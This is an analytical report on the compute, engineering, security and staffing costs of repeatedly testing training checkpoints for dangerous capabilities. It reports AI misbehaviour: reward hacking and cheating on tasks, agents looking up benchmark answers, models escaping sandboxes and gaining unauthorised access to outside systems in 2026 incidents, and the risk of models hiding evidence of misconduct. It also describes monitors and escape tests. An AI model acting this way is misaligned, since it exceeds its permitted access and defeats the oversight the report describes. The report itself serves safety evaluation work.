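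Anthropic's monitoring of training, not a dangerous capability evaluation, led to the rollback. The company did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training, and has since built tools to watch for bad behavior during RL.

A rollback may also work less well for a dangerous ability than for a bad habit like reward hacking, which came from faulty environments that Anthropic could fix. Skill at hacking computers probably comes in part from general programming skill, so a model retrained from an earlier checkpoint may develop the same ability again unless the developer also gives up some of the programming skill.

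#### How often it pays to test

A rough calculation shows how much testing the saved training would justify. Let c be the cost of one round of tests, L the length of the run in days, T the number of days between tests, and v the cost of a day's training. Let q be the chance that a test result makes the developer discard training at some point in the run. An ability appears, on average, halfway between two tests, so

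expected cost = c × L ÷ T + q × v × T ÷ 2

The first term is the cost of testing and the second is the cost of wasted training. The total is lowest when

T = √(2cL ÷ (qv))

This resembles the formula for saving checkpoints against hardware failures, because both balance the cost of a precaution against the work lost without it.

The illustrative pretraining run costs $112 million, or about $1.24 million a day over 90 days. If each round of tests costs $8,700 and there is a 10% chance of discarding training, the cheapest schedule is a round about every three and a half days, or 25 rounds. If the chance is 1%, the cheapest schedule is a round every 11 days, or eight rounds. Even if the developer is certain to discard training once, the cheapest schedule is about one round a day, or 80 rounds.

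Testing all 1,000 checkpoints costs far more than testing a small fraction of them. If there is a 10% chance of discarding training, going from 25 tests to 1,000 adds about $8.5 million in testing costs and reduces expected waste by only about $215,000.

This counts only wasted training, but a developer may care much more about theft of the weights or harm the model causes inside the company. For 1,000 tests to be the best choice at the same 10%, each day of delay in finding the ability would have to cost about $1.9 billion. That could happen if an undetected ability brought a 1% chance per day of a disaster costing $200 billion, the size of harm Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, because the expected loss would then be $2 billion a day. The cost of discarded training is far too small to justify testing every checkpoint, so the case for doing so rests on how likely a severe harm is during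 the few days between less frequent tests.

If the full suite takes a day to run and check, testing once a day detects a new capability an average of a day and a half after it appears. Testing every two hours reduces that delay only to just over a day. Beyond that point, speeding up the suite shortens the delay more than testing more often does.

### Sharing evidence between neighbouring checkpoints

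A developer that tests many checkpoints doesn't have to measure each one from scratch, because a model changes little in two hours. The scores of neighbouring checkpoints are almost repeated measurements of the same model, so averaging them removes much of the noise.

A common method is the exponential moving average, in which each new score nudges a running average:

new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous average

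A smaller α gives a smoother curve that responds more slowly. The usual choice for a window of N checkpoints is α = 2 ÷ (N + 1). If the noise in each score is independent, this reduces the variance to 1/N of a single score's variance, the same as averaging N separate scores.

Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, used this method while adapting small language models to new languages. They recorded scores every 250 training steps, or about every 2.6 billion tokens, and smoothed them over 20 checkpoints because they fluctuated heavily, especially on grammar tests. They relied on earlier evidence that smoothing makes it easier to tell which of two models is better partway through training.

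*Signal and Noise* (2025) treats this kind of variation as coming from changes in the model itself during training, so extra attempts can't remove it. Even if a developer made 10,000 attempts on one checkpoint and measured it almost perfectly, that checkpoint might still be unusually good or bad compared with those on either side of it.

On a hacking test, ten attempts on each of 20 neighbouring checkpoints, smoothed together, give about as precise a score as 200 attempts on one checkpoint. At $10 an attempt, this could cut the cost of testing each checkpoint from $2,000 to $100. Using a different ten tasks each time would also cover all 71 tasks about every seven checkpoints. The developer would need to make the groups of tasks similarly difficult, or an easy group would look like a rise in ability.

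Smoothing delays the response to a sudden jump in scores. With a window of 20, the average is mostly made up of older scores, so it takes about seven checkpoints to move halfway to the new level. That is about 15 hours if the developer tests 1,000 checkpoints over 90 days (one every 2 hours 10 minutes), but a week if it tests once a day. Smoothing therefore suits frequent, small tests much better than occasional large ones.

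Smoothing scores across checkpoints can also hide rare successes. If a model solves a very hard task once in 300 attempts spread over 20 checkpoints, the smoothed score hardly moves, so a developer should look at every first success separately. If all 300 attempts fail, that limits the average success rate across the checkpoints to about 1%, but the newest checkpoint's rate could be higher if the ability is growing.

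Earlier checkpoints can also help a developer choose the next questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses item response theory to match questions to a model's ability, and tests the method on 61 to 94 evenly spaced checkpoints of each of six models. It estimates the difficulty of the questions from 102 other language models, excluding post-trained models. Matching questions to ability avoids relying on a fixed set that becomes too easy as training continues, but it requires difficulty estimates from many similar models, which private hacking tasks rarely have.

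### A tiered schedule

Most of the savings come from running light tests often and compute-heavy ones rarely. Perlitz and colleagues used the same idea to compare finished models, running a light first pass on all of them and testing only the strongest in detail. During a training run, a developer can collect signals that take almost no extra compute at every checkpoint, run a small automated suite at some checkpoints, and run the full suite at a few.

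The cost is the sum over the tiers:

total cost = Σ (checkpoints in the tier × cost per checkpoint)

The example below assumes a run with 1,000 checkpoints over 90 days. At every checkpoint, the developer measures how well the model predicts 1 million tokens of text kept out of training, which costs about $5 at Opus 5's input price. At every tenth checkpoint, it runs the $210 question set and the sequential hacking test, with limits set for 100 checkpoints. The hacking test averages about 44 attempts while the success rate is still 10%. At every hundredth checkpoint, the developer runs the full suite.

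| Tier | Checkpoints | Cost per checkpoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of unseen text | 1,000 | $5 | $5,000 |
| Question set and sequential hacking test | 100 | $650 | $65,000 |
| Full suite | 10 | $5,200–$8,700 | $52,000–$87,000 |
| All three tiers | | | $122,000–$157,000 |
| Full suite at every checkpoint, for comparison | 1,000 | $5,200–$8,700 | $5.2–$8.7 million |

The tiered schedule costs about a fiftieth as much as running the full suite on every checkpoint, and the saving is similar if attempts are more expensive. At AISI's maximum of $60 per hacking attempt, the tiers would cost up to about $550,000, compared with $26 million. The middle tier would then cost slightly more than the schedule's full suites, so a developer with expensive hacking tasks should look for savings there first.

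Evaluation compute is proportional to the number of checkpoints tested. Running the illustrative 10-billion-token agentic suite at all 1,000 pretraining checkpoints takes 8% as many operations as pretraining, and running it at only ten takes 0.08%. If the developer tests fewer pretraining checkpoints, it also has fewer to fine-tune before testing.

The tiered schedule keeps much of the early warning because the middle tier tests the model about every 22 hours. If hacking success doubles from 10% to 20%, one test has an 80% chance of detecting the change, and the chance that at least one of two consecutive tests detects it is 96% if their errors are independent. An alarm can trigger the full suite immediately, which costs at most $8,700 each time, plus the cost of the extra attempts that the sequential test makes when the success rate has risen.

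The tiered schedule is slowest to detect increases in abilities that only the full suite measures. In this example, those include AI research, so the developer could learn of an increase in this ability up to nine days late. Research tasks are hard to move into the middle tier because each one may need hours on several processors. A developer that worries most about AI research could run one or two of the tasks at every tenth checkpoint instead of all seven at every hundredth.

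Simplified versions of dangerous capability tests could take less compute to run on every checkpoint. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes rewriting text-generation tasks as multiple-choice questions. The method is partly meant to reduce the cost of monitoring a model throughout training, and it keeps every question, unlike methods that drop some. A biology test rewritten this way would show whether a checkpoint recognises a correct protocol, which is easier than writing one. A rise in that score would be a reason to run the original test, but a high score alone would not show that the model is dangerous.

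### Pretraining loss as the cheapest signal

The bottom tier in the example measures pretraining loss. Loss is the average surprise at each token of a text:

loss = −(1 ÷ n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, meaning that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Training software already calculates loss on the training text, and measuring it on unseen text takes one forward pass over a fixed sample. Hillebrandt called this easy and cheap in 2023 and contrasted it with tests of real abilities, which were hard to run.

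In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes the strongest recent case for watching loss. Pachocki sees training as building a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, and argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from this process. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them now (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If that is right, falling loss could prompt a developer to look for abilities that its existing suite does not cover.

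OpenAI's figures also show how developers could use loss to decide when to test. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares 13 OpenAI models on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Testing at every drop of 0.02 would have meant about one test a year before that point and about eight a year after it. Spacing tests by raw compute would have missed whatever part of the speed-up came from better algorithms. The sample was small, though, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the acceleration may be a measurement artefact.

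#### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but thinks it makes a poor limit on its own.

One objection to a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect RL. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, Kaplan compared OpenAI models on a general index of ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

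Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's chart, where loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A developer that tested only when loss fell would have had little reason to test in those years, even though its models were improving quickly through post-training.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much capability progress loss doesn't capture. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov calculated loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models, but if it does, scheduling evaluations by loss alone would miss about half of the progress.

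Kaplan's other objections concern companies' incentives. A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker, and so avoid a limit while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. They think outside auditors could catch obvious tricks like this, perhaps by briefly retraining the model to reveal what the company had hidden, but might find subtler cases hard to judge. Kaplan also worries that a cap on loss would push companies to rely more on RL, where faulty environments can teach models to misbehave.

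Most of these objections matter less when a developer is monitoring its own training run. A company has little reason to fool itself, unless it has promised to stop or run expensive tests at a certain loss. Davidmanheim objects that loss per token isn't comparable between companies because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, but every checkpoint in a run normally splits text in the same way. The objection about RL still applies in full, because loss is a useful signal during pretraining but is almost no guide to what a model learns afterwards.

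During RL, the signals that take little compute are success rates on the training tasks and automated reading of transcripts. But a model that has learned to cheat will show rising success rates without becoming more capable, as could have happened with Mythos Preview if nobody had read its outputs. A developer should therefore run more of its middle-tier tests during RL, using separate tasks with answers that are hard to fake.

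Even in pretraining, a smooth fall in loss may not show when a particular ability appears. Hillebrandt notes that loss improves early and abilities follow later, sometimes suddenly, and suggests checking whether loss can predict them. A developer can use records from previous models to compare the loss at which each ability appeared. If that loss varies widely from model to model, the developer should run the full suite at fixed points, whether or not the loss has changed.

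### Tools built for repeated testing

General-purpose tools for model development already include much of what a tiered schedule needs. The best-documented example is *olmo-eval* (2026), open-source software from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the OLMo models. Ai2 built it to run the same benchmarks repeatedly on a model as it changes, whereas most existing tools either score finished models or run agents in sandboxes.

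The software defines a test separately from how a model takes it, so a developer can run the same questions directly on every checkpoint and with search tools and a scaffold on a few. Benchmarks that only need answers run without a container, a type of sandbox, because containers use extra resources. Tests in which the model writes and runs code still use one. Ai2 contrasts this with Harbor, another open framework, which runs everything in containers.

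It also compares the answers of two checkpoints question by question, with everything else held fixed. It gives a standard error with each overall score, along with the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. This would quickly show a developer whether its middle tier was too small to detect the rises it was meant to catch.

Consistency matters as much as speed, because a change of prompt between two checkpoints could look like a change in ability. For this reason, olmo-eval stores the settings of every run in the same format as its results. Ai2 developed an earlier standard, OLMES, because different teams had scored the same models on the same benchmarks with different prompts and got results that others could not reproduce. Ai2 designed olmo-eval for ordinary benchmarks, so a developer using it for hacking tests would have to supply its own tasks and make sure the containers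 could hold a model trying to break out.

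## The engineering and staff that repeated testing needs

A tiered schedule saves money only if the tests start and finish without an engineer setting up each one. For each checkpoint it tests, the developer must export the weights, load them onto processors and serve the model. The developer's software then starts the sandboxes, runs the attempts, grades them and stores the logs, and someone reviews anything that looks strange. Token prices cover little of this work beyond running the attempts.

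### From saved weights to a running model

Training software spreads a model's weights over thousands of processors in a layout suited to training. To export a checkpoint, the developer gathers the weights, discards the training algorithm's working state and converts the weights to a format that the serving software can read. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024), a study of two training clusters, gives the usual sizes as 2 bytes for each weight and 14 for the working state that goes with it. If the illustrative frontier model has 1.6 trillion weights in total, one exported copy takes 3.2 terabytes. Storing 1,000 copies for a month at an assumed $20 a terabyte would cost $64,000, about 1% of the cost of running the full suite on all of them.

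Serving the model takes at least 20 H100 chips, because its weights fill 1.6 terabytes when compressed to 1 byte each and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Four standard servers, with 32 chips in total, leave some room for cached transcripts. If loading the model onto them takes ten minutes, it uses about 5 chip-hours, or $11 at $2 per chip-hour. That adds little to the illustrative agentic suite, which takes about 1,300 chip-hours with caching. The question set takes only about 11 chip-hours, so loading would make up a third of the combined total.

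Hu and colleagues measured a similar loss when they ran a model with 7 billion weights on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Loading the model and preparing the text took over a minute, 29.5% of the whole job. The GPU sat idle for the last 42 seconds, another 19%, while CPUs ran the model's programs to check them. That left only about half of the job for answering the questions. On other tests, grading could take up to 30 minutes with the GPU still reserved.

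These measurements date from 2023 and come from a small model, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier developer, but the remedies still apply. Hu and colleagues suggest storing the prepared text for reuse and combining several tests into one job, so that the weights load only once. A developer can also release the GPUs as soon as the model has finished writing and grade the answers on cheaper machines.

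Measuring pretraining loss takes so little compute that loading the weights costs more than running the test. The training processors already hold the weights, but interrupting training to use them is expensive. If 26,000 processors stop for ten seconds to switch to a test and back, the developer loses 72 processor-hours, or about $144. Sending a copy of the weights to a separate server, as LMMS-Engine's tool does, avoids the interruption.

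#### Waiting for processors

Evaluations made up most of the jobs in both clusters that Hu and colleagues studied. In one cluster, evaluation used 0.8% of GPU time, while pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94% of GPU time. Evaluation jobs needed the fewest GPUs and finished soonest, but they waited longest to start. The operators reserved most of the cluster for pretraining, and engineers submitted evaluations in large batches at low priority to run on spare capacity.

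Under that arrangement, a dangerous capability test waits behind the training it is supposed to check. A developer can reserve chips for testing instead, but then pays for them while they sit idle between tests. Reserving 32 chips for a 90-day run costs about $138,000, roughly the list price of all the tests in the tiered schedule. On the earlier assumptions, those tests would keep the chips busy less than a fifth of the time. Using the chips for other work between tests recovers most of the waste, as long as tests can interrupt that work immediately.

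Repeated testing is easier to set up during RL because the training software already serves recent weights to generate rollouts and starts sandboxes for the agentic ones. Tests can use much of the same machinery. Pretraining checkpoints need the most new engineering, because the developer may have to fine-tune each one before testing it.

#### Failed jobs

In the same cluster, 6.7% of evaluation jobs ran into errors, none of them caused by faulty GPUs. At that rate, running ten jobs on each of 1,000 checkpoints would produce about 670 failed jobs. Software can retry these automatically if it can distinguish a job that broke from one in which the model failed the task.

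That distinction is harder to make with agents. Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds can fail silently, which makes a model look weaker than it is. Several of their scaffolds broke when OpenAI removed an interface setting they relied on. In a safety test, the same fault could make a dangerous checkpoint look harmless, so a sudden drop in scores deserves as much investigation as a sudden rise.

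### Hundreds of sandboxes at once

An agentic attempt can take a long time even when it costs little. If the model writes 1,000 tokens at each step at 50 tokens a second, and each command takes ten seconds, a 100-step attempt lasts 50 minutes. The 355 hacking attempts in the illustrative suite would take 12 days if run one after another.

Running them in parallel solves this but takes substantial engineering. Kapoor and colleagues cut their evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware). They built from scratch the software that starts, configures and shuts down these machines. The software also has to match each task to the right hardware, because some tasks need only an ordinary processor and others need a GPU with a lot of memory.

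The middle tier's sequential test checks the evidence after every attempt, which conflicts with running attempts in parallel. The test needs 44 attempts on average, which would take about 37 hours one at a time, longer than the 22 hours between middle-tier tests. Batches of ten would cut that to a little over four hours. The developer would sometimes run a few more attempts than it needed, but at $10 each, that is worth paying for an answer the same day.

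### Tasks that outlast the gap between checkpoints

Attempts can run in parallel, but the steps within each attempt must run in sequence. A 50-million-token attempt of about 500 steps would last more than four hours at the speed above. The training run that Lablup monitored saved a checkpoint every 2 hours 13 minutes, so it would have saved, or nearly reached, two more checkpoints by the time the attempt ended.

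Some tasks have much longer time limits. RE-Bench gives an agent up to eight hours and MLE-bench gives it 24. The number of checkpoints under test at once is roughly

checkpoints under test = length of the longest task ÷ time between checkpoints

which is about four for an eight-hour task and eleven for a 24-hour one. Each checkpoint has different weights, so each needs its own copy of the model in memory. Eleven copies on 32 chips each would occupy 352 chips.

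Those chips would do little work towards the end of a long task, because an agent that has started an eight-hour training experiment may write nothing until the experiment finishes. Holding 32 chips for 24 hours costs about $1,500, which adds 18–30% to the cost of the illustrative suite. The developer can avoid some of this cost by unloading a checkpoint while its agents wait and reloading it when their experiments finish. If each load takes ten minutes, this is worthwhile for waits of an hour or more, but the software has to save the state of every sandbox and restart each agent correctly.

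By the time a 24-hour task finishes, training has moved on by about eleven checkpoints. Running the tested model on more chips would not shorten this delay if the task's own experiments determine how long it takes. The developer must keep each checkpoint's weights until its last result arrives, in case it wants to rerun a surprising attempt. The testing software therefore has to mark a checkpoint for keeping before the tests begin, or the training software may delete it.

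### Logs that nobody can read in full

A 100-step attempt produces about 500,000 tokens of commands, results and reasoning. The 355 hacking attempts would produce about 178 million tokens, or roughly 130 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need almost 9,000 hours to read the logs from one checkpoint.

A second model can read the transcripts first and pass the suspicious ones to staff. Reading a 500,000-token transcript once costs $2.50 at Claude Opus 5's input price, which is 27% of the $9.25 cost of the attempt that produced it. Reviewing only a sample is cheaper. Anthropic says it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time before the summer of 2026, but otherwise generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

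Reviewing logs can change how a score is interpreted. When Kapoor and colleagues had a language model inspect logs from four benchmarks, it found that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Others had used the wrong credit card to book flights. On a web research benchmark, an instruction not to guess had lowered some models' scores because they withheld answers they had already found. In a hacking test, a model would look more capable than it is if it found the hidden text by cheating, and less capable if it gave up because of a badly worded instruction.

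Developers also have to protect the logs. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and said companies should treat the tools that record it as security-critical. The software therefore has to write logs somewhere the agent cannot reach. The logs may also contain working attacks, so a developer would want to limit which employees can copy them.

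### Security costs added in 2026

Testing a model's hacking ability became more expensive after the incidents of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI models in a hacking evaluation escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Anthropic then found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers from a third party's test environment, where somebody had mistakenly left internet access open. Both companies changed how they run tests.

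#### OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring that works in stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole course of the attempt. OpenAI requires this for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, an unreleased model that might have critical hacking ability, it monitors all use that involves tools.

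OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, not of the company's total compute, and the figure varies a lot between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its compute it monitors and does not plan to pass the cost on to customers.

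In RL, the developer has to monitor the rollouts as well as the tests. Generating rollouts takes a quarter of RL's operations, so monitoring all of them would add 5% to the compute for RL. Monitoring the tests of 100 RL checkpoints in the earlier example would add 0.5%. Most of the monitoring compute would therefore go to training rollouts, which the developer would have to monitor even without dangerous capability tests.

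Alerts also take up staff time. When the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Its statement does not include a false-alarm rate. If one agentic attempt in 1,000 set off such an alert, running the full suite on 1,000 checkpoints would page the three teams about 400 times in 90 days, or four or five times a day. The tiered schedule would page them about eight times in total.

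#### The pauses

The same statement reports that OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while engineers hardened the research systems and extended the monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety. As of 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold while the company did smaller-scale training and evaluations.

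Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, which also stopped tests. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then went through the workloads one by one. In August, a significant number were still waiting to move to stronger sandboxes with tighter network controls. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move.

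OpenAI says that meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give a figure. A run like the illustrative one costs about $1.24 million a day, so two weeks of idle processors would cost about $17 million, twice the highest estimate for running the full suite on every checkpoint. OpenAI probably lost less per chip, because it could give the processors other work. Testing also accounts for only part of the pause, since concerns about Astra's abilities and about alignment contributed to it. But a developer that relies on frequent hacking tests has to plan for weeks when it cannot run them.

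Anthropic paused hacking evaluations of its unreleased models by outside groups, and briefly paused its own. It also stopped its riskier RL environments for several weeks. While the evaluations were on hold, it built a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk hacking sandboxes to stronger isolation and searched the transcripts of recent tests. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach outside resources, but did find misconfigurations that models had used.

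#### Checks before each test

Before a hacking evaluation, Anthropic now asks outside partners to confirm that the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the model's own interface. It also asks them to keep the access keys outside the sandbox and to tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, phrased as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("you do not have internet access"). Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself. In the July incidents, Claude was told it had no internet access when it did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

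Before the test, the partner also has the model under evaluation look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to escape, under close human supervision. The partner confirms that each challenge is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often try other approaches, which may take them outside the limits of the test.

Software can repeat the configuration check before every test with almost no extra work. The escape attempt needs supervision each time, and repeating it matters because each checkpoint is a new model that may find a weakness the previous one missed. At two hours of supervision each, 1,000 checkpoints would take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Anthropic wrote the guidance for partners who test a few models. Someone testing every checkpoint could repeat the escape attempt only when the sandbox changes or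 the hacking score rises, but they could miss a checkpoint that had become better at escaping without improving on the ordinary hacking tasks.

#### Wider security work

Anthropic also reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from training to safeguards. The effort began in April, before the July incidents, and aimed to protect the whole company, including its model weights and customer data, so it does not count as staffing for evaluations. Anthropic says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

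Outside evaluators also have to pay for security. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to get internal data through an entry point that METR had left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. An evaluator that tests checkpoints continuously would hold keys to unreleased models for months, which would make it a more attractive target than one with access for a few days.

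### Building tests and keeping them working

Some of the work happens once and serves every checkpoint. The largest piece is the platform that runs the tests. AISI spent two years building its own, which it describes in its *Engineering Playbook*, a public guide with links to the code where that is open. The guide divides the platform into five layers:

- Evaluate, the framework for defining and scoring tests, which is Inspect
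- Isolate, the sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work
- Connect, a layer between researchers and model providers that records requests and controls spending
- Run, the machines, data and computing power that researchers work with
- Scale, the supercomputer-scale systems that host the largest open models

Sharing this software saves other teams a lot of work. Apollo Research gave up its own evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, saying Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR built its testing platform on Inspect. A frontier developer already has large parts of the last three layers for its ordinary research, so its extra work is mainly the tests and containment.

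Connecting a test to the platform takes less time than building the platform, but staff must do it again for each new test. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built a common interface, which cut the time to hours.

Abbas and colleagues describe this work in more detail, drawing on eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals, a public collection that then held more than 70 tests. They organised volunteers into five-week groups, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan for the manager and a colleague to review, implemented the test and submitted it for further review. Volunteers also checked each other's work in pairs. Somebody read the logs by hand to confirm that a strong model or a person could complete the tasks, and to look for faulty tools and ways to cheat.

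The maintainers compared each new version with published results and investigated if the score differed by more than 5%. Scores differed this much fairly often, because the original researchers had not published settings such as the temperature. The maintainers had to repeat the manual checks whenever somebody updated a test, which they called a substantial burden and hoped to automate.

These volunteers were adapting tests that other people had already designed. A dangerous capability suite needs original tasks, and the developer has to keep them private so that later models don't learn the answers in training. For each task, the developer may have to build vulnerable computer systems, write a reliable grader and check that no shortcut exists. At an assumed 40 hours a task, the 71 hacking tasks would take 2,840 hours to create.

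#### Human baselines

To interpret a success rate, a developer needs to know how hard the tasks are for people. If three skilled people attempt each of the 71 tasks and the average task takes three hours, these human baselines take another 639 hours. Including the task-building time above, the total is about 3,500 hours, or $350,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. This cost is the same whether the developer tests ten checkpoints or 1,000.

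Tasks and human baselines have to be renewed as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update for the last quarter of 2026, warns that the abilities it tracks are getting harder to measure. It has eleven contributors and an appendix on estimating task difficulty and collecting human baselines. If tasks have to lengthen as fast as AISI's estimated time horizons, nearly sixfold a year, the hours needed for human baselines will grow just as fast. A set of baselines that took 639 hours would take about 3,750 a year later. Baselining a single task as long as The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, with three experts would take 60 hours.

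A developer can estimate how long a task takes a skilled person instead of measuring it, but an error in the estimate moves the threshold. If the developer rates a two-hour task at ten hours, a model that completes it would look far more capable than it is.

#### Repairs

Tasks also break when software inside the sandbox goes out of date, a target stops responding, or a model discovers an unintended solution. Anthropic's RL environments give some idea of how common defects are. In April 2026 the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed the environments. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and ways to cheat, and reinstated those only after fixing them.

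These were training environments, which Anthropic was producing faster than it could check, so a carefully built test suite may have a lower defect rate. But training environments and test tasks both consist of instructions, a sandbox and a grader, and can fail in the same ways. If 10% of the 71 hacking tasks needed repair, engineers would have about seven to fix.

When a developer repairs a task in the middle of a training run, scores from before and after the repair no longer measure the same thing. The developer can rerun the repaired tasks on earlier checkpoints. For seven tasks with five attempts each, at $10 per attempt, this costs $350 per checkpoint, or $175,000 if the developer finds the fault after 500 checkpoints. The developer can instead leave the seven tasks out of the comparison, which makes it less precise.

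### Work that returns with each checkpoint

Other work must be repeated each time the weights change, and the most open-ended part of it is elicitation. Abbas and colleagues point out that the best prompts and scaffolds differ between models, and that trying every option is computationally infeasible. For consistency, they used the same simple set-up for all models, and accepted that it might favour some of them.

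The same choice arises between checkpoints, because a model that has just learned to use tools well may need a different scaffold to demonstrate that skill. One reasonable compromise is to keep the set-up fixed for the frequent tests and spend time on elicitation only before the full suite.

Experts may also have to grade answers that a program can't check, such as a plan for a laboratory procedure. A second model can do some of this grading, but experts then have to check that its grades are reliable, and check again if the style of the answers changes. When a score jumps, staff have to find out why, which may mean reading transcripts, rerunning attempts and looking for faults in the sandbox.

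The table puts assumed hours on this work, since no developer publishes its own. The expert grading covers 100 answers at 15 minutes each.

| Work | Hours per checkpoint | 10 checkpoints | 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 16 | 160 | 16,000 |
| Supervised escape test | 2 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Expert grading | 25 | 250 | 25,000 |
| Investigating odd results | 4 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Total | 47 | 470 | 47,000 |

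One person could do the work for ten checkpoints during a 90-day run if they had all the necessary skills. A thousand checkpoints would need about 90 people working full time. At $100 an hour, which is low for this field, their labor would cost $4.7 million, close to the $5.2 million to $8.7 million for the tests themselves.

Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than money. Few people can judge a virology protocol or improve an agent's scaffold for hacking, and a developer can't hire 90 of them for three months. Each new generation of chips lowers token prices but doesn't reduce the hours of work these experts must do. To test every checkpoint, a developer therefore has to automate nearly all of the routine testing and reserve human work for the few tests that raise an alarm.

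### Following up a serious result

Investigating an alarm can take far more work than running the test that raised it. After the Hugging Face incident, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated on site at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they spent six days there in total and took no payment from OpenAI. That is at most 18 person-days, excluding work done elsewhere before METR published its findings on 26 August.

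Checking the safeguards took longer. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic. METR can afford such projects because it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which must also fund its other research.

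These figures cover follow-up work, not routine tests, so multiplying them by the number of checkpoints would be a mistake. They are useful for deciding how many staff to set aside. If alarms during a run led to two investigations, each taking three people six days, the developer would need 36 working days from people who understand both the model and its test environment. The same people would probably also run the next round of tests.

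### How much AI agents can take over

Language models already do much of the monitoring by reading transcripts, blocking suspicious actions and selecting cases for people to review. Anthropic has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI is investing in models that continuously test its security boundaries with simulated attacks. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon. Per-checkpoint work suits models well because it repeats similar checks on each new set of weights.

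If agents took over 90% of the hours in the table, testing 1,000 checkpoints would still take 4,700 hours of human work, enough to occupy about nine people for the 90 days. The remaining 10% is harder to automate. A model can grade a biology answer, but experts have to establish that the grades are right. Agents could also search for better prompts for each checkpoint, but if a search failed, evaluators couldn't tell from that whether the checkpoint lacked the ability or the agent had searched badly.

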